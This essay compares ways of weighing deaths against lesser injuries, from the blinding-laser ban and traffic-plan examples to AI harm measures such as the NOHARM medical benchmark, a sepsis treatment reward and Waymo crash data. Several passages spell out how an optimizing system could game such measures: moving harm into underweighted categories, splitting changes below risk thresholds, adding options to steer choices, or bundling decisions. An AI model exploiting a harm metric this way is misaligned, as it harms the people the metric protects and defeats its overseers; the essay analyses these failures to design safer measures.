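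So the reply works for someone who thinks going blind is at least 30% as bad as dying, but not for anyone who accepts the published DALY weight. The first view isn't outlandish, especially since DALY weights count only loss of health. The ICRC's campaign also stressed the severe depression that sudden blindness can cause.

Most people would say death is worse than blindness, and they could still support the campaign against lasers. The US memorandum added that government disability tables rated blindness no higher than other permanent disabilities. This is a reply to people who think blindness is a uniquely bad wound, but it doesn't address whether blindness is better than death.

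**Would blinding replace killing?** The argument depends mostly on the word "instead" in the third premise. Coupland expects armies to use new weapons together with old ones, so lasers would make soldiers easier to kill by conventional means. Lasers might also hit people who would not otherwise have been shot. At the weight of 0.187, blinding a hundred soldiers does as much harm as 18.7 deaths, about the number expected from 75 rifle hits. Lasers would therefore reduce total harm only if at least three-quarters of the people they blinded would otherwise have been shot, again ignoring nonfatal rifle wounds.

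The premise is also doubtful as a moral principle. A country may have the death penalty and still forbid its courts to blind a murderer as a milder sentence. People who support that ban think some injuries are wrong to inflict deliberately, even on someone who would prefer them to death.

### Other reasons for the ban

Many lawful wounds are as permanent as blindness, so permanence alone does not explain the ban on blinding weapons. The US memorandum argued that no law requires the effects of wounds to end when the war does. The ICRC's 1996 figures include 19 lower limbs lost to bullets, a lasting harm from a lawful weapon.

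The laser is distinctive because its design leads so predictably to one permanent injury. ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury* says that the general rule covers weapons that would inevitably cause serious permanent disability. A bullet may hit an arm and leave a wound that heals, whereas a blinding laser is designed only to blind. In its memorandum, the US replied that a laser's effect varies with distance, weather and protective equipment. That is true, but these factors only explain how a blinding laser can fail to do what an army would presumably buy it to do.

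Predictability also burdens the people deciding whether to use a weapon. Coupland suggests that people find it abhorrent when scientists use knowledge of the human body to design a weapon that attacks a particular function. This reaction is evidence of what people value, but weaker evidence of how much victims suffer.

Even the best hospitals had no effective treatment for laser damage to the retina. This is a good reason to prefer a wound that doctors can treat, but it doesn't establish that blinding is worse than killing, because death is also untreatable. The reason would also disappear if doctors learned to treat the damage.

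Another argument is that blinded veterans place a burden on their families and on society, though the families of dead soldiers also bear a loss. A harm measure that counted the cost of caring for survivors but gave too little weight to their lives would favour weapons that left no survivors.

The strongest case for the ban is that the injury is predictable and that lasers would probably add to the harm of war and replace little of it. Nobody can check the second claim, because states banned the weapon before armies had used it widely enough to produce casualty figures. If lasers did replace rifles in some battle, the ban would lead to more deaths. On the figures used here, shooting a hundred soldiers instead of blinding them would kill 25. Supporters of an absolute ban have to accept those deaths or show that the situation is too rare to matter.

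### Weapons that seldom kill

The same issue arises with weapons that police and armies call non-lethal or less-lethal. Rubber bullets, for example, are meant to stop people while being less likely than live ammunition to kill them. But a rubber bullet that hits the face can destroy an eye, and a police force judged only by deaths would have no reason to care where its officers aimed.

Coupland objects that the word "non-lethal" obscures how long the victim will be disabled. Anyone who works out how much of a chemical or how much energy disables a person temporarily has also learned how much would disable them permanently or kill them. On a battlefield nobody can control the dose each person receives, so a weapon with a low average death rate may still kill or maim the people closest to it or most vulnerable.

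A low death rate can be misleading for a weapon that disables a great many people. Only 3.9% of the ICRC's mine patients died in hospital, but the survivors lost 859 lower limbs. Mines are not less-lethal weapons, and the hospital figures omit deaths in the field.

The Red Cross wound grades are reasonable for planning surgery, but they would not fill the gap because they are useless for comparing lasting harm. Giannou and Baldan restrict the score to penetrating wounds, so a rubber bullet that burst an eye without breaking the skin would get no grade. Even a metal fragment that entered the eye could count as grade 1, since the hole is small. The list of vital structures includes the brain, chest, abdomen and major blood vessels, but not the eyes, so if the fragment stayed in the eye, the full classification would describe the injury as a "small, simple wound".

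To judge less-lethal weapons, a city or police force would need to follow people hit by them and record lost sight, brain injury and other disabilities separately from deaths. It would also need to record how often officers used the weapons. If officers fired rubber bullets where they would never have fired live rounds, total harm could rise even if each shot were less dangerous.

### Separate limits, and injuries excluded at any price

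A harm measure could follow the SIrUS criteria, which set a separate limit for each kind of harm instead of combining them into a weighted total. A weapon has to stay within every limit, so a low death rate cannot make up for blinding people. In the traffic example, a limit of 150 lost legs a year would rule out Plan B however few people died under it.

SIrUS expressed several of its limits as shares of the people injured, so a weapon could meet them by causing more light injuries. Suppose a weapon injures 100 people and kills 30 of them in the field, which fails the 25% limit on field deaths. If a new version scatters extra fragments that lightly wound another 50 people, the share of deaths falls to 20% and the weapon passes, although it kills just as many people and injures 50 more. An optimizer could lower the share of severe injuries on a city's roads in the same way, by causing more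 bruises. The city should therefore limit the number of severe injuries per resident or per journey, not their share of all injuries.

An excluded injury also needs a definition that a designer cannot evade by changing the technology. States banned dum-dum bullets in 1899 because they made large wounds, but Coupland notes that manufacturers can make a legal bullet travel faster, so that it could make equally large wounds. McClelland points out that a state could also interpret a weapon's characteristics so that the weapon falls outside a treaty's definition.

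The laser ban has a similar weakness. Doswald-Beck reports that the ICRC wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several countries would agree only to ban blinding with lasers. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and it exempts blinding that is incidental to another use. This wording matters for weapons such as the American rifle laser, whose official purpose was to detect and jam optical equipment. The protocol narrows the loophole by requiring armies to take all feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers.

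The exemption had a practical reason. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and Britain worried that soldiers would avoid a legitimate device for fear of being accused of blinding someone on purpose. A ban on every instance of an injury can be impossible to obey. The city could not adopt a rule that nobody may ever lose a leg, because both of its plans would break the rule, and probably so would any other plan that kept traffic moving.

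The city could, however, exclude designs that foreseeably cause a particular injury. For example, a roadside cable might stop cars from crossing into oncoming traffic but cut off a leg of nearly every motorcyclist who hits it. The city could forbid the cable and anything else with that effect, even if a weighted total favoured the cable. If no other barrier worked as well, some car drivers would die because of the ban.

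## Rules for combining severities

A weighted total and a set of separate limits can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two traffic plans, and a city could reasonably adopt several other rules. In the table below, *d* is the number of deaths, *n* is the number of people who lose a leg, and *w* is the weight of a lost leg when a death counts as 1. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the longer menu of 26 plans.

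| Rule | Chooses the plan with | Plan A | Plan B | Choice | Choice from the 26 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.039 | the lowest *d* + *wn* | 23.9 | 21.7 | B | 12 deaths, 244 lost legs |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.105 | the lowest *d* + *wn* | 30.5 | 41.5 | A | 20 deaths, 100 lost legs |
| Equal count | the lowest *d* + *n* | 120 | 310 | A | 25 deaths, 75 lost legs, or 24 and 76 |
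| Priority order, deaths first | the lowest *d*, using *n* only to break ties | 20 | 10 | B | 0 deaths, 700 lost legs |
| Cap of 150 lost legs | the lowest *d* among plans where *n* is at most 150 | Allowed | Excluded | A | 17 deaths, 139 lost legs |
| Lowest worst case | the lowest total at its least favourable weight | 1,036 DALYs | 1,108 DALYs | A | 17 deaths, 139 lost legs |
| Smallest maximum regret | the smallest possible excess over the best plan | 216 DALYs | 72 DALYs | B | 12 deaths, 244 lost legs |
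| Unanimity, starting from Plan A | a lower total than the current plan at every plausible weight, if there is one | Current plan | Fails | A | Any plan with 14 to 19 deaths |

The last three rules are for a city that is unsure how much weight to give a lost leg. They use the survey interval for its disability weight, 0.023 to 0.059. The facts are the same in every row, but the choices from the longer menu run from 25 deaths and 75 lost legs to no deaths and 700 lost legs.

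### How an optimizer exploits each rule

An optimizer that minimizes a weighted sum of harms will shift harm toward categories whose weights are too low. Suppose two injuries are each as bad as 0.05 of a death, but the city's table weights one at 0.04 and the other at 0.06. If they are equally common, the errors cancel and the yearly total is correct. A system can then improve its score by replacing 100 of the injuries weighted at 0.06 with 149 of those weighted at 0.04. The measured harm falls from the equivalent of 6 deaths to 5.96, while the real harm rises from 5 to 7.45. Weights that are right on average can therefore still be unsafe, and a table with 50 categories has many more pairs that an optimizer could exploit.

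The equal count gives a death too little weight, and a priority order gives lost legs too little. The priority order ignores lost legs unless two plans tie on deaths, and no two plans on the longer menu do.

Under a cap, lost legs count for nothing up to the limit, and beyond it no number of lives saved can justify one more. The system would choose a plan with 150 lost legs and 1,000 deaths over one with 151 lost legs and no deaths. Below the limit, it accepts more lost legs whenever that prevents deaths. From Plan A it would go on to 17 deaths and 139 lost legs, the last plan that fits under the cap. If one death is really as bad as ten lost legs, this raises the true harm slightly, from 300 to 309. It also leaves little margin for chance, because if the injuries are independent accidents, a plan expected to result in 139 lost legs will exceed 150 in about one year out of six.

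A cap is more useful as a backstop to a weighted sum than on its own. Suppose the city wrongly set the weight of a lost leg at zero. If a death counts as ten lost legs, a cap of 150 lost legs would hold the true harm to 309 instead of 700, close to the best available total of 300. The cap adds some harm if the city's weight was right. At the DALY weight of 0.039, the best plan has 12 deaths and 244 lost legs, and the capped plan, with 17 deaths and 139 lost legs, adds about 36 DALYs, a little less than one death. That seems a small increase for the protection, though the cap covers only the injuries that someone thought to cap.

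### Choosing when the weight is uncertain

A plan's total increases linearly with the weight, so a city that can assign probabilities to the possible weights needs only their probability-weighted average. At the midpoint of the range, 0.041, Plan B has the lower total, 892 DALYs against Plan A's 964. The other three rules are for people who are not confident assigning those probabilities.

The worst-case rule judges each plan at its least favourable weight. Every plan on the menu scores worst at the highest weight, so the rule uses 0.059 and ignores the rest of the range. Its result also depends on the unit of harm. The city could just as well count harm in lost legs, with one death equal to between 16.9 and 43.5 of them. The least favourable case is then the highest value of a death, at which Plan A totals 970 lost legs and Plan B 735, so the rule now picks B. Anyone who can choose the unit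 can therefore control which plan is selected.

Regret is the gap between a plan's total and the lowest total available at the same weight. At a weight of 0.023, Plan A's total is 216 DALYs higher than Plan B's. At 0.059, Plan B's total is 72 DALYs higher than Plan A's. Choosing B therefore risks less regret, and in this case measuring in lost legs instead of DALYs gives the same answer.

The weakness of the regret rule is that the choice between two plans can depend on which other plans are considered. If the city considers only the plans with at least ten deaths, it picks the one with 13 deaths and 219 lost legs. If it also considers the ten plans with fewer deaths, it switches to a plan that was already available, with 12 deaths and 244 lost legs. A system that drafts the list of plans could therefore steer the decision by adding extreme options.

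Under the unanimity rule, the city changes plans only if the new plan is better at every plausible weight. Plan B is worse than Plan A at any weight above 0.05, so A stays. If the city were already running B, B would stay, because A is worse at any weight below 0.05. This is a good rule for a system that keeps proposing changes, since it blocks every trade whose benefit depends on a disputed weight.

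The longer menu allows more moves. From Plan A, the city may move to any of the six plans with 14 to 19 deaths, but once it adopts a plan with 17 or fewer, no further change passes. It could end with 17 deaths or with 14, depending on which plan was proposed first. Someone other than the system should set the order of proposals, for the same reason that someone else should set the baseline.

### Why a priority order breaks down under risk

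A city compares plans using estimates, and two plans will hardly ever have exactly the same number of expected deaths. Suppose one plan has 10 expected deaths and 300 lost legs, and another has 9.999999 expected deaths and 100,000 lost legs. A deaths-first order picks the second plan, accepting 99,700 more amputations for a one-in-a-million chance of saving one life. Because the order considers lower categories only when expected deaths are tied, those categories will hardly ever affect the choice. Supporters of such orders acknowledge this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), written with AI safety in mind, sets out conditions under which an AI system's preferences take this form, and notes that the system will prefer an infinitesimal gain on its first objective to a large gain on its second.

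In Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, the difficulty becomes a choice between three ways of treating a chance *p* of the graver harm:

- Any chance above zero is decisive. Nearly everything a city does has some chance of killing someone, so this rules out almost any action.
- Only certainty is decisive. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority never applies.
- A chance is decisive if it exceeds some threshold. Each of two actions may then be acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead, while the two together are forbidden.

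An optimizer could exploit a threshold by splitting its decisions into small pieces. Suppose the city ignores any change that adds less than a 0.001 chance of a death. Its system retimes the signals at 1,000 junctions, and each change prevents a few bruises but adds a 0.0009 chance of a death. Each change falls below the threshold, but together they have a 59% chance of killing at least one person. Applying the threshold to the whole series avoids this, but Huemer points out that a large enough series will exceed any threshold. For example, courts that convict people only when their guilt is extremely likely will still almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials.

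Another repair limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer tests it with a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways, where the limit on any innocent person's risk is 10%. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shooting because the man's risk is above the limit, but it allows the destruction of a city because each resident's risk is only 10%. A traffic system under such a limit could likewise hurt any number of people if it spread the risk widely enough.

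Giving death an infinite weight also makes it impossible to distinguish large risks of death from small ones. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. An infinite loss multiplied by any of these chances is still infinite, so the three medicines come out equally bad.

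Smith proposes keeping deaths and lesser harms as separate numbers, which ranks the medicines correctly, and letting the doctor ignore negligible risks. Ignoring every improbable risk can destabilise the theory, so Smith would call a risk negligible when its outcome would be abnormal enough, whatever its probability. This probably would not help a city much, because a few deaths a year are a normal result of running its roads.

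Huemer prefers to give the graver harm a finite weight, however large, and multiply it by the probability, so the city would again be using a weighted sum. If one death counts as much as 20 lost legs, a one-in-a-million chance of a death counts the same as a one-in-50,000 chance of a lost leg.

### Can enough small harms outweigh a death?

Finite weights have a consequence that many people reject. If a headache has any fixed weight above zero, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts this and argues for it with a chain:

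1. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations.
2. That many mutilations are less bad than some larger number of a slightly lesser injury.
3. The same holds at each step down, through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
4. If one outcome is less bad than a second, and the second is less bad than a third, then the first is less bad than the third.
5. So one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches.

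The American injury weights contain a chain of this kind. One death equals 1.7 grade 5 injuries, and one grade 5 injury equals 2.2 of grade 4. One grade 4 injury equals 2.5 of grade 3, one grade 3 injury equals 2.2 of grade 2, and one grade 2 injury equals 15.7 of grade 1. Multiplying the unrounded rates gives the official figure of 333 minor (grade 1) injuries per death.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject either one of the links or step 4. Rejecting the first link means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross doubts anyone seriously believes. A city that puts deaths first rejects this link. Rejecting a later link means holding that some injury short of death is worse than any number of slightly lesser injuries, which Norcross finds even less plausible.

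The chain has to reach headaches in a finite number of steps, and it may never get there. If the badness of each injury fell from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 to 1.25 and so on, the chain could continue forever without dropping below 1. *Aggregating harms* (Carlson, 2008) also argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The gap matters less to a city, because its list of injuries is finite. Once the city sets a finite exchange rate between each injury and the next one down, it has also set a rate between the first and the last.

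Stuart Rachels devised the spectrum argument against step 4, and Larry Temkin developed it. It starts with a very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture. The next life has four years of slightly milder pain, the next has eight years of still milder pain, and so on down to a hangnail that hurts for millions of years. Each life seems worse than the one before, since doubling the length of a pain matters more than slightly reducing its intensity. Yet most people would choose the hangnail over the torture. If all these judgements are right, "worse than" is not transitive.

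Norcross thinks the last judgement is the mistaken one. Twenty-four doublings turn two years into more than 32 million years, and nobody can imagine a hangnail lasting that long. Two years is the same fraction of 32 million years as 2.6 minutes is of an 80-year life.

The other reply, which does not depend on anyone's imagination, is that if torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain, it must have some feature that hangnails lack. The first life in the series without that feature should be better than the one just before it, but the argument assumed that every life is worse than the one before. So a defender of the spectrum argument who explains the last judgement this way has to give up an earlier one.

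Rejecting step 4 would also be awkward for a harm measure. Norcross describes a runaway trolley that will kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people headaches, depending on the track. If each outcome is worse than one of the other two, the driver has no best option and could keep switching between tracks, as the hospital could between its three tuberculosis treatments.

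Norcross adds that ordinary policy trades lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, but few people think the country is obliged to adopt one, even though driving faster is mainly a convenience. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to reach a similar conclusion. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a bad headache for a day. So one death is better than five million bad headaches.

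The second step of that argument is doubtful. A person may sensibly take a tiny risk to avoid a headache of their own, but it does not follow that someone else may let a stranger die to spare other people headaches. The speed limit is more persuasive evidence, because governments impose its risks on everybody. But it may show only that people don't think about the deaths.

### Adding up only the harms that are close enough

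Many philosophers take a middle position called limited aggregation, in which enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) defends a version in which everyone whose health is at stake has a claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On this view, the right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

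Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own interest ahead of a stranger's. Someone may use their only medicine to prevent their own paralysis, even if a stranger then dies, so paralysis is relevant to death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache is not relevant to death.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, most of them from a philosophy student group or mailing list. About 64% gave answers that fit this view, 31% would always save the life, and 4% would let enough cases of either condition outweigh it. This sample is weak evidence of what the public thinks, but there is some evidence from Oregon. In 1990, officials there ranked treatments for the state's poorest patients by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

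Losing a leg is much closer to paralysis than to a headache, and most people would probably forgive someone for saving their own leg before a stranger's life. If so, limited aggregation treats the deaths and lost legs in the traffic plans as a weighted sum does, and only the anti-aggregation view supports putting deaths first. Limited aggregation differs from a weighted sum on minor injuries. In a large city almost every plan puts somebody's life at stake, so injuries too slight to be relevant to death would almost never count. A system could then cause them without limit, just as it could if the measure left them out.

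Relevance also makes the choice between two options depend on what other options are available. In one of Voorhoeve's examples, a health service can save 1,000 people from paralysis or a billion people from losing a finger, and it should save the fingers. If it is given a third option, saving one person from death, fingers are no longer relevant and it should save the 1,000 from paralysis. The third option changes the choice even though the service doesn't take it. Voorhoeve compares this with a promise. Someone with a spare room may keep it empty, but if they owe an old friend a stay, they must either take in the friend or do something better with the room, such as housing a refugee. This is a reasonable defence of a person's choices, but it is less reassuring for a system that can add options and so change which harms are relevant.

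Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found a worse problem when injuries within a group differ in severity. A lifeboat can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or 10 facing a severe one. The mild impairments are relevant to the severe ones and outweigh them, so the crew sets off towards the 100. Then they learn that another person, who is dying, is with the 100. Mild impairments are not relevant to death, so the 100 no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew must turn around and save the 10 because the larger group has one more person in danger.

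This happens if each claim has to be strong enough relative to the strongest claim on either side. Comparing it only with claims on the other side avoids the problem in the lifeboat case but fails elsewhere. Suppose ten severe impairments just barely outweigh one death. Now add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single mild impairment counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion do not because they are compared with a death. The decision can then switch to the dying person's side, even though the other side gained a billion claims and the dying person's side gained only one. Tomlin tried two further versions and suspects that none can avoid both kinds of failure.

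Bundling decisions can also reverse them. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) reworks an objection by the philosopher Joe Horton with four groups of patients.

| Decision | Groups in competition | Group to save |
|---|---|---|
| First ward | 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
| Second ward | 100 paralysed or 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
| Both at once | 1 death and 100 paralysed, or 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | The death and the paralysed |

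The hospital saves the limbs and fingers if it decides ward by ward, but the other two groups if it makes one decision for all the wards. Hart proves that every limited-aggregation view has cases like this and argues that they are tolerable, by analogy with a team of weaker players beating a team of stronger ones. But teammates affect one another's play, and it is harder to see how patients on separate wards affect one another's claims. The reversal is a practical danger for a traffic system, which could present its choices junction by junction or as one plan for the whole city, whichever scored better.

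Philosophers still defend the middle position. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) answers Tomlin's objections and argues that, when there are more than two options, supporters of the position should understand a claim as a reason to choose one option over another specific option. Chappell (2025) opposes the position in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, holding that five people tortured to death is five times as bad as one. Whoever is right about headaches, a weighted sum is harder to manipulate than the relevance rules, because grouping decisions differently or adding options doesn't change how it ranks two plans. A city that shares the intuition about headaches could give trivial injuries a very small weight and cap their number.

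### Learning with the categories kept apart

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. A city that trained its traffic system this way would have to decide how much a lost leg counts relative to a death before training began. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with a list, which could have separate entries for deaths and lost legs. The system can then learn several policies that balance these harms differently, and people can choose one after seeing how many deaths and lost legs each would cause.

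Peter Vamplew and colleagues have argued since 2018 that using separate rewards suits the problem of aligning AI with human aims. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises their case: separate rewards may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward. A 2021 argument held that a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) explains that Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that even if a single reward could represent the desired behaviour, writing it down may require knowing in advance how much of one objective to trade for another.

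A fixed weight can rule out the best plan. Suppose a third traffic plan leads to 16 deaths and 190 lost legs. It has fewer deaths than Plan A and fewer lost legs than Plan B, but no fixed weight per lost leg makes it the best of the three. At a weight of 0.05 it totals 25.5, against 25 for each of the others, and at any other weight at least one of them has a lower total. Now suppose the city's clinics can fit only 200 artificial legs a year, and use the disability weights of 0.039 for a treated amputee and 0.173 for an untreated one. The third plan is now the best, with a total of 23.4 against 23.9 for Plan A and 35.1 for Plan B. A single reward could allow for this only if its designers had thought of the clinics before training. With separate totals for deaths and lost legs, the city could still notice the problem afterwards.

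Standard methods for training language models compress people's preferences into a single reward or a yes-or-no label, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). The survey argues that this hides context-dependent trade-offs and encourages reward hacking. Some researchers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, but *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that resolving conflicts between such scores remains an open problem. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that combining objectives into a single sum causes the "alignment tax", where pushing for more safety makes a model less helpful or worse at reasoning. It describes a shift towards finding the whole Pareto frontier.

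Keeping the scores separate only postpones the choice of an exchange rate. Plans A and B are both on the frontier, and the city must still choose one to run. Separate scores also don't help with a harm that is missing from the list, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to an omitted attribute whether or not the others are added together.

Caps such as "at most 20 deaths and 150 lost legs a year" can serve as the target set in a theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell. The theorem concerns a player who receives a list of payoffs in each round of a repeated game and wants the averages to approach a target set. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how researchers have described the training of language models in these terms. The procedure compares the current payoffs with the nearest point in the target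 set and adjusts the system's behaviour towards that point.

The guarantee requires a convex target set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, and a player who finds the exact best response every time. The two caps define a convex set, but a neural network trained on approximate, learned estimates of value does not find the exact best response every time. A city that trained its system this way would still have to count the lost legs to check whether the cap had held.

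## Harm measures used in AI systems and laws

Researchers, companies and lawmakers already measure the harm that AI systems cause or might cause. Many of these measures would be unsafe to optimize, though they work well enough for comparing products or deciding which accidents a company must report.

### Medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a test of the medical advice that AI systems give to doctors. The test is based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. The 2026 version has 100 cases, plus ten variants of each that change irrelevant details, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. The rating determines whether a model should recommend the action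 and how much a mistake counts.

| Rating | What the model should do | A mistake counts as | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend it | Severe harm by omission | 24 |
| 8 | Recommend it | Moderate harm by omission | 8 |
| 7 | Recommend it | Mild harm by omission | 1 |
| 4–6 | Either | No harm | 1/3 |
| 3 | Leave it out | Mild harm by bad advice | 1 |
| 2 | Leave it out | Moderate harm by bad advice | 8 |
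| 1 | Leave it out | Severe harm by bad advice | 24 |

Wu and colleagues report results for 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following a model's advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed.

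A measure of wrong advice alone would therefore have missed at least four in five of the severe errors. It would also have ranked the options almost backwards. A system that never recommends anything would get a perfect score, even though recommending nothing was more dangerous than using any of the models. Training a model on such a measure would probably make it say less and less, shifting harm from bad advice to missing advice.

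NOHARM's main score guards against this by combining precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of a model's recommendations that the physicians thought appropriate. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended, so a model that recommends nothing has a recall of zero. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are less convincing. Wu and colleagues tried many sets of multipliers and chose the lowest at which small changes to them barely altered the order of the models. This is sensible for ranking models, because readers can be fairly confident that the order doesn't depend on the exact numbers. But the weights weren't based on how bad the harms are, so they don't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. A system trained on the score would still trade severe harms for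 mild ones at that rate.

Suppose a treatment plan consists of one critical referral, with a weight of 24, and 30 pieces of minor advice, with a combined weight of 30, and a model has room for only part of it. Giving only the minor advice yields a recall of 30/54, or 56%, while giving only the referral yields 44%. Few real cases would be this uneven, since the average case lists about 42 actions of every kind, including the bad ones. But some of the tests limited the model to 200 words, so a model may have to choose which actions to include.

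A harm also counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. If two called it severe and the third called it moderate, it counted as moderate, with a third of the weight. Wu and colleagues adopted the rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy. The rule makes the severe category more trustworthy, but the published rates therefore leave out some harms that most of the physicians thought severe.

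The score leaves out some harm. Precision covers only recommendations that match something on the list for that case, so a dangerous suggestion that nobody foresaw does not lower the model's score. The researchers compiled the lists largely from the suggestions of eight language models, and newer models may make different mistakes. The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient in each case. If a model sent every patient with a headache for an urgent scan, other people would wait longer for their scans, but the score would not include that delay.

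Harm can also arise when a physician turns an AI's advice into a treatment plan. In a randomized study of 101 physicians, those with access to AI wrote better treatment plans than those without it, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had made. A model can raise its recall by listing more actions, and a busy doctor may then overlook the urgent one. Wu and colleagues checked whether long answers were inflating the scores and found that penalizing length hardly changed the ranking, but this check did not measure what a doctor would notice in a long answer.

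### A reward for survival

Some AI systems use the harm measure as their reward. The best-known medical example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every few hours it chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. It received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

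This reward is the deaths-only measure applied to one patient at a time. The system earns the same 100 points whether a patient recovers completely or needs dialysis for life. This omission matters in practice because high doses of vasopressors can severely reduce blood flow to the hands and feet, and some people who survive sepsis lose fingers, toes or whole limbs. A system with this reward would choose a treatment that slightly improved survival, however many more amputations it caused.

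Critics have mostly questioned instead whether hospital records can support such advice at all. The sickest patients tend to get the highest doses and also tend to die. Unless the records capture exactly how sick those patients were, a system may attribute their deaths to the drugs, even with a richer reward.

Other researchers have given sepsis systems intermediate rewards, for example when the patient's blood lactate falls (a high level suggests that tissues lack oxygen) or when a score of organ failure improves. These rewards help a system learn because they arrive within hours rather than at the end of treatment. They cover more of the patient's condition, but they still don't count a lost limb. They also add weights that can be wrong. If the rewards are too large, the system may choose a treatment that improves the readings quickly over one that gives the patient a better chance of living.

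Adding amputation to the measure would be simple in principle. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so at a weight of 0.05, the break-even value for the traffic plans, a lost leg would subtract 10 points. Finding out which patients lost a leg after leaving intensive care would be harder.

### How a self-driving car weighs a collision

A self-driving car has to compare possible injuries several times a second. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published a planning method for this in 2023. The car considers many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one imposes on everybody nearby:

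risk to a person = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The planner estimates harm as a number from 0 to 1, based mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more, so the planner assigns its occupants a higher harm value. It estimates harm separately for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle around them. The planner then combines several principles. It tries to keep the total risk low, gives extra weight to whoever faces the worst outcome, avoids spreading risk unequally, takes account of who created the danger and observes a maximum acceptable risk.

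This resembles a weighted sum with a cap, and the extra principles protect against some kinds of harm shifting. A plain sum would let the car move any amount of risk onto one cyclist if that lowered the total slightly. The weakness is that the harm figure depends on the physics of the impact, so two collisions with the same change in speed can get the same number even if one breaks a leg and the other cuts it off.

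Once cars are on the road, their operators can count crashes instead of predicting them. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows of the table below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

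| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| An injury, when vehicles met at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| An injury, when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Unlike the comparison of the two traffic plans, this one does not depend on how severities are weighted against each other. Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes where the human rate would give 58, and 180 crashes with only lesser injuries where it would give 966, so Waymo does better under any positive weights. Three is a small count, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The highest true average that is plausible given a count of three is about nine serious crashes over that distance, which would still be about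 85% below the human rate.

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about one in six of those expected from human drivers. Red-light cameras also raised the share of rear-end crashes, but they increased the number too, whereas Waymo has fewer than expected from human drivers. The larger share still matters for the weights, because rear-end collisions often cause whiplash, and the "any reported injury" row counts lasting whiplash the same as a grazed elbow.

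Waymo's most serious category has a similar problem. It includes any crash in which police recorded someone as killed or incapacitated, so a death and a badly broken leg count equally. It also counts crashes rather than people, so a collision that kills four counts once. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, deaths might have fallen far less than 95%, and the combined figure would not show it. With so few events, a separate count of deaths would be too unreliable to support much of a comparison, which is a fair reason for combining them, but one that will weaken as the cars cover more miles.

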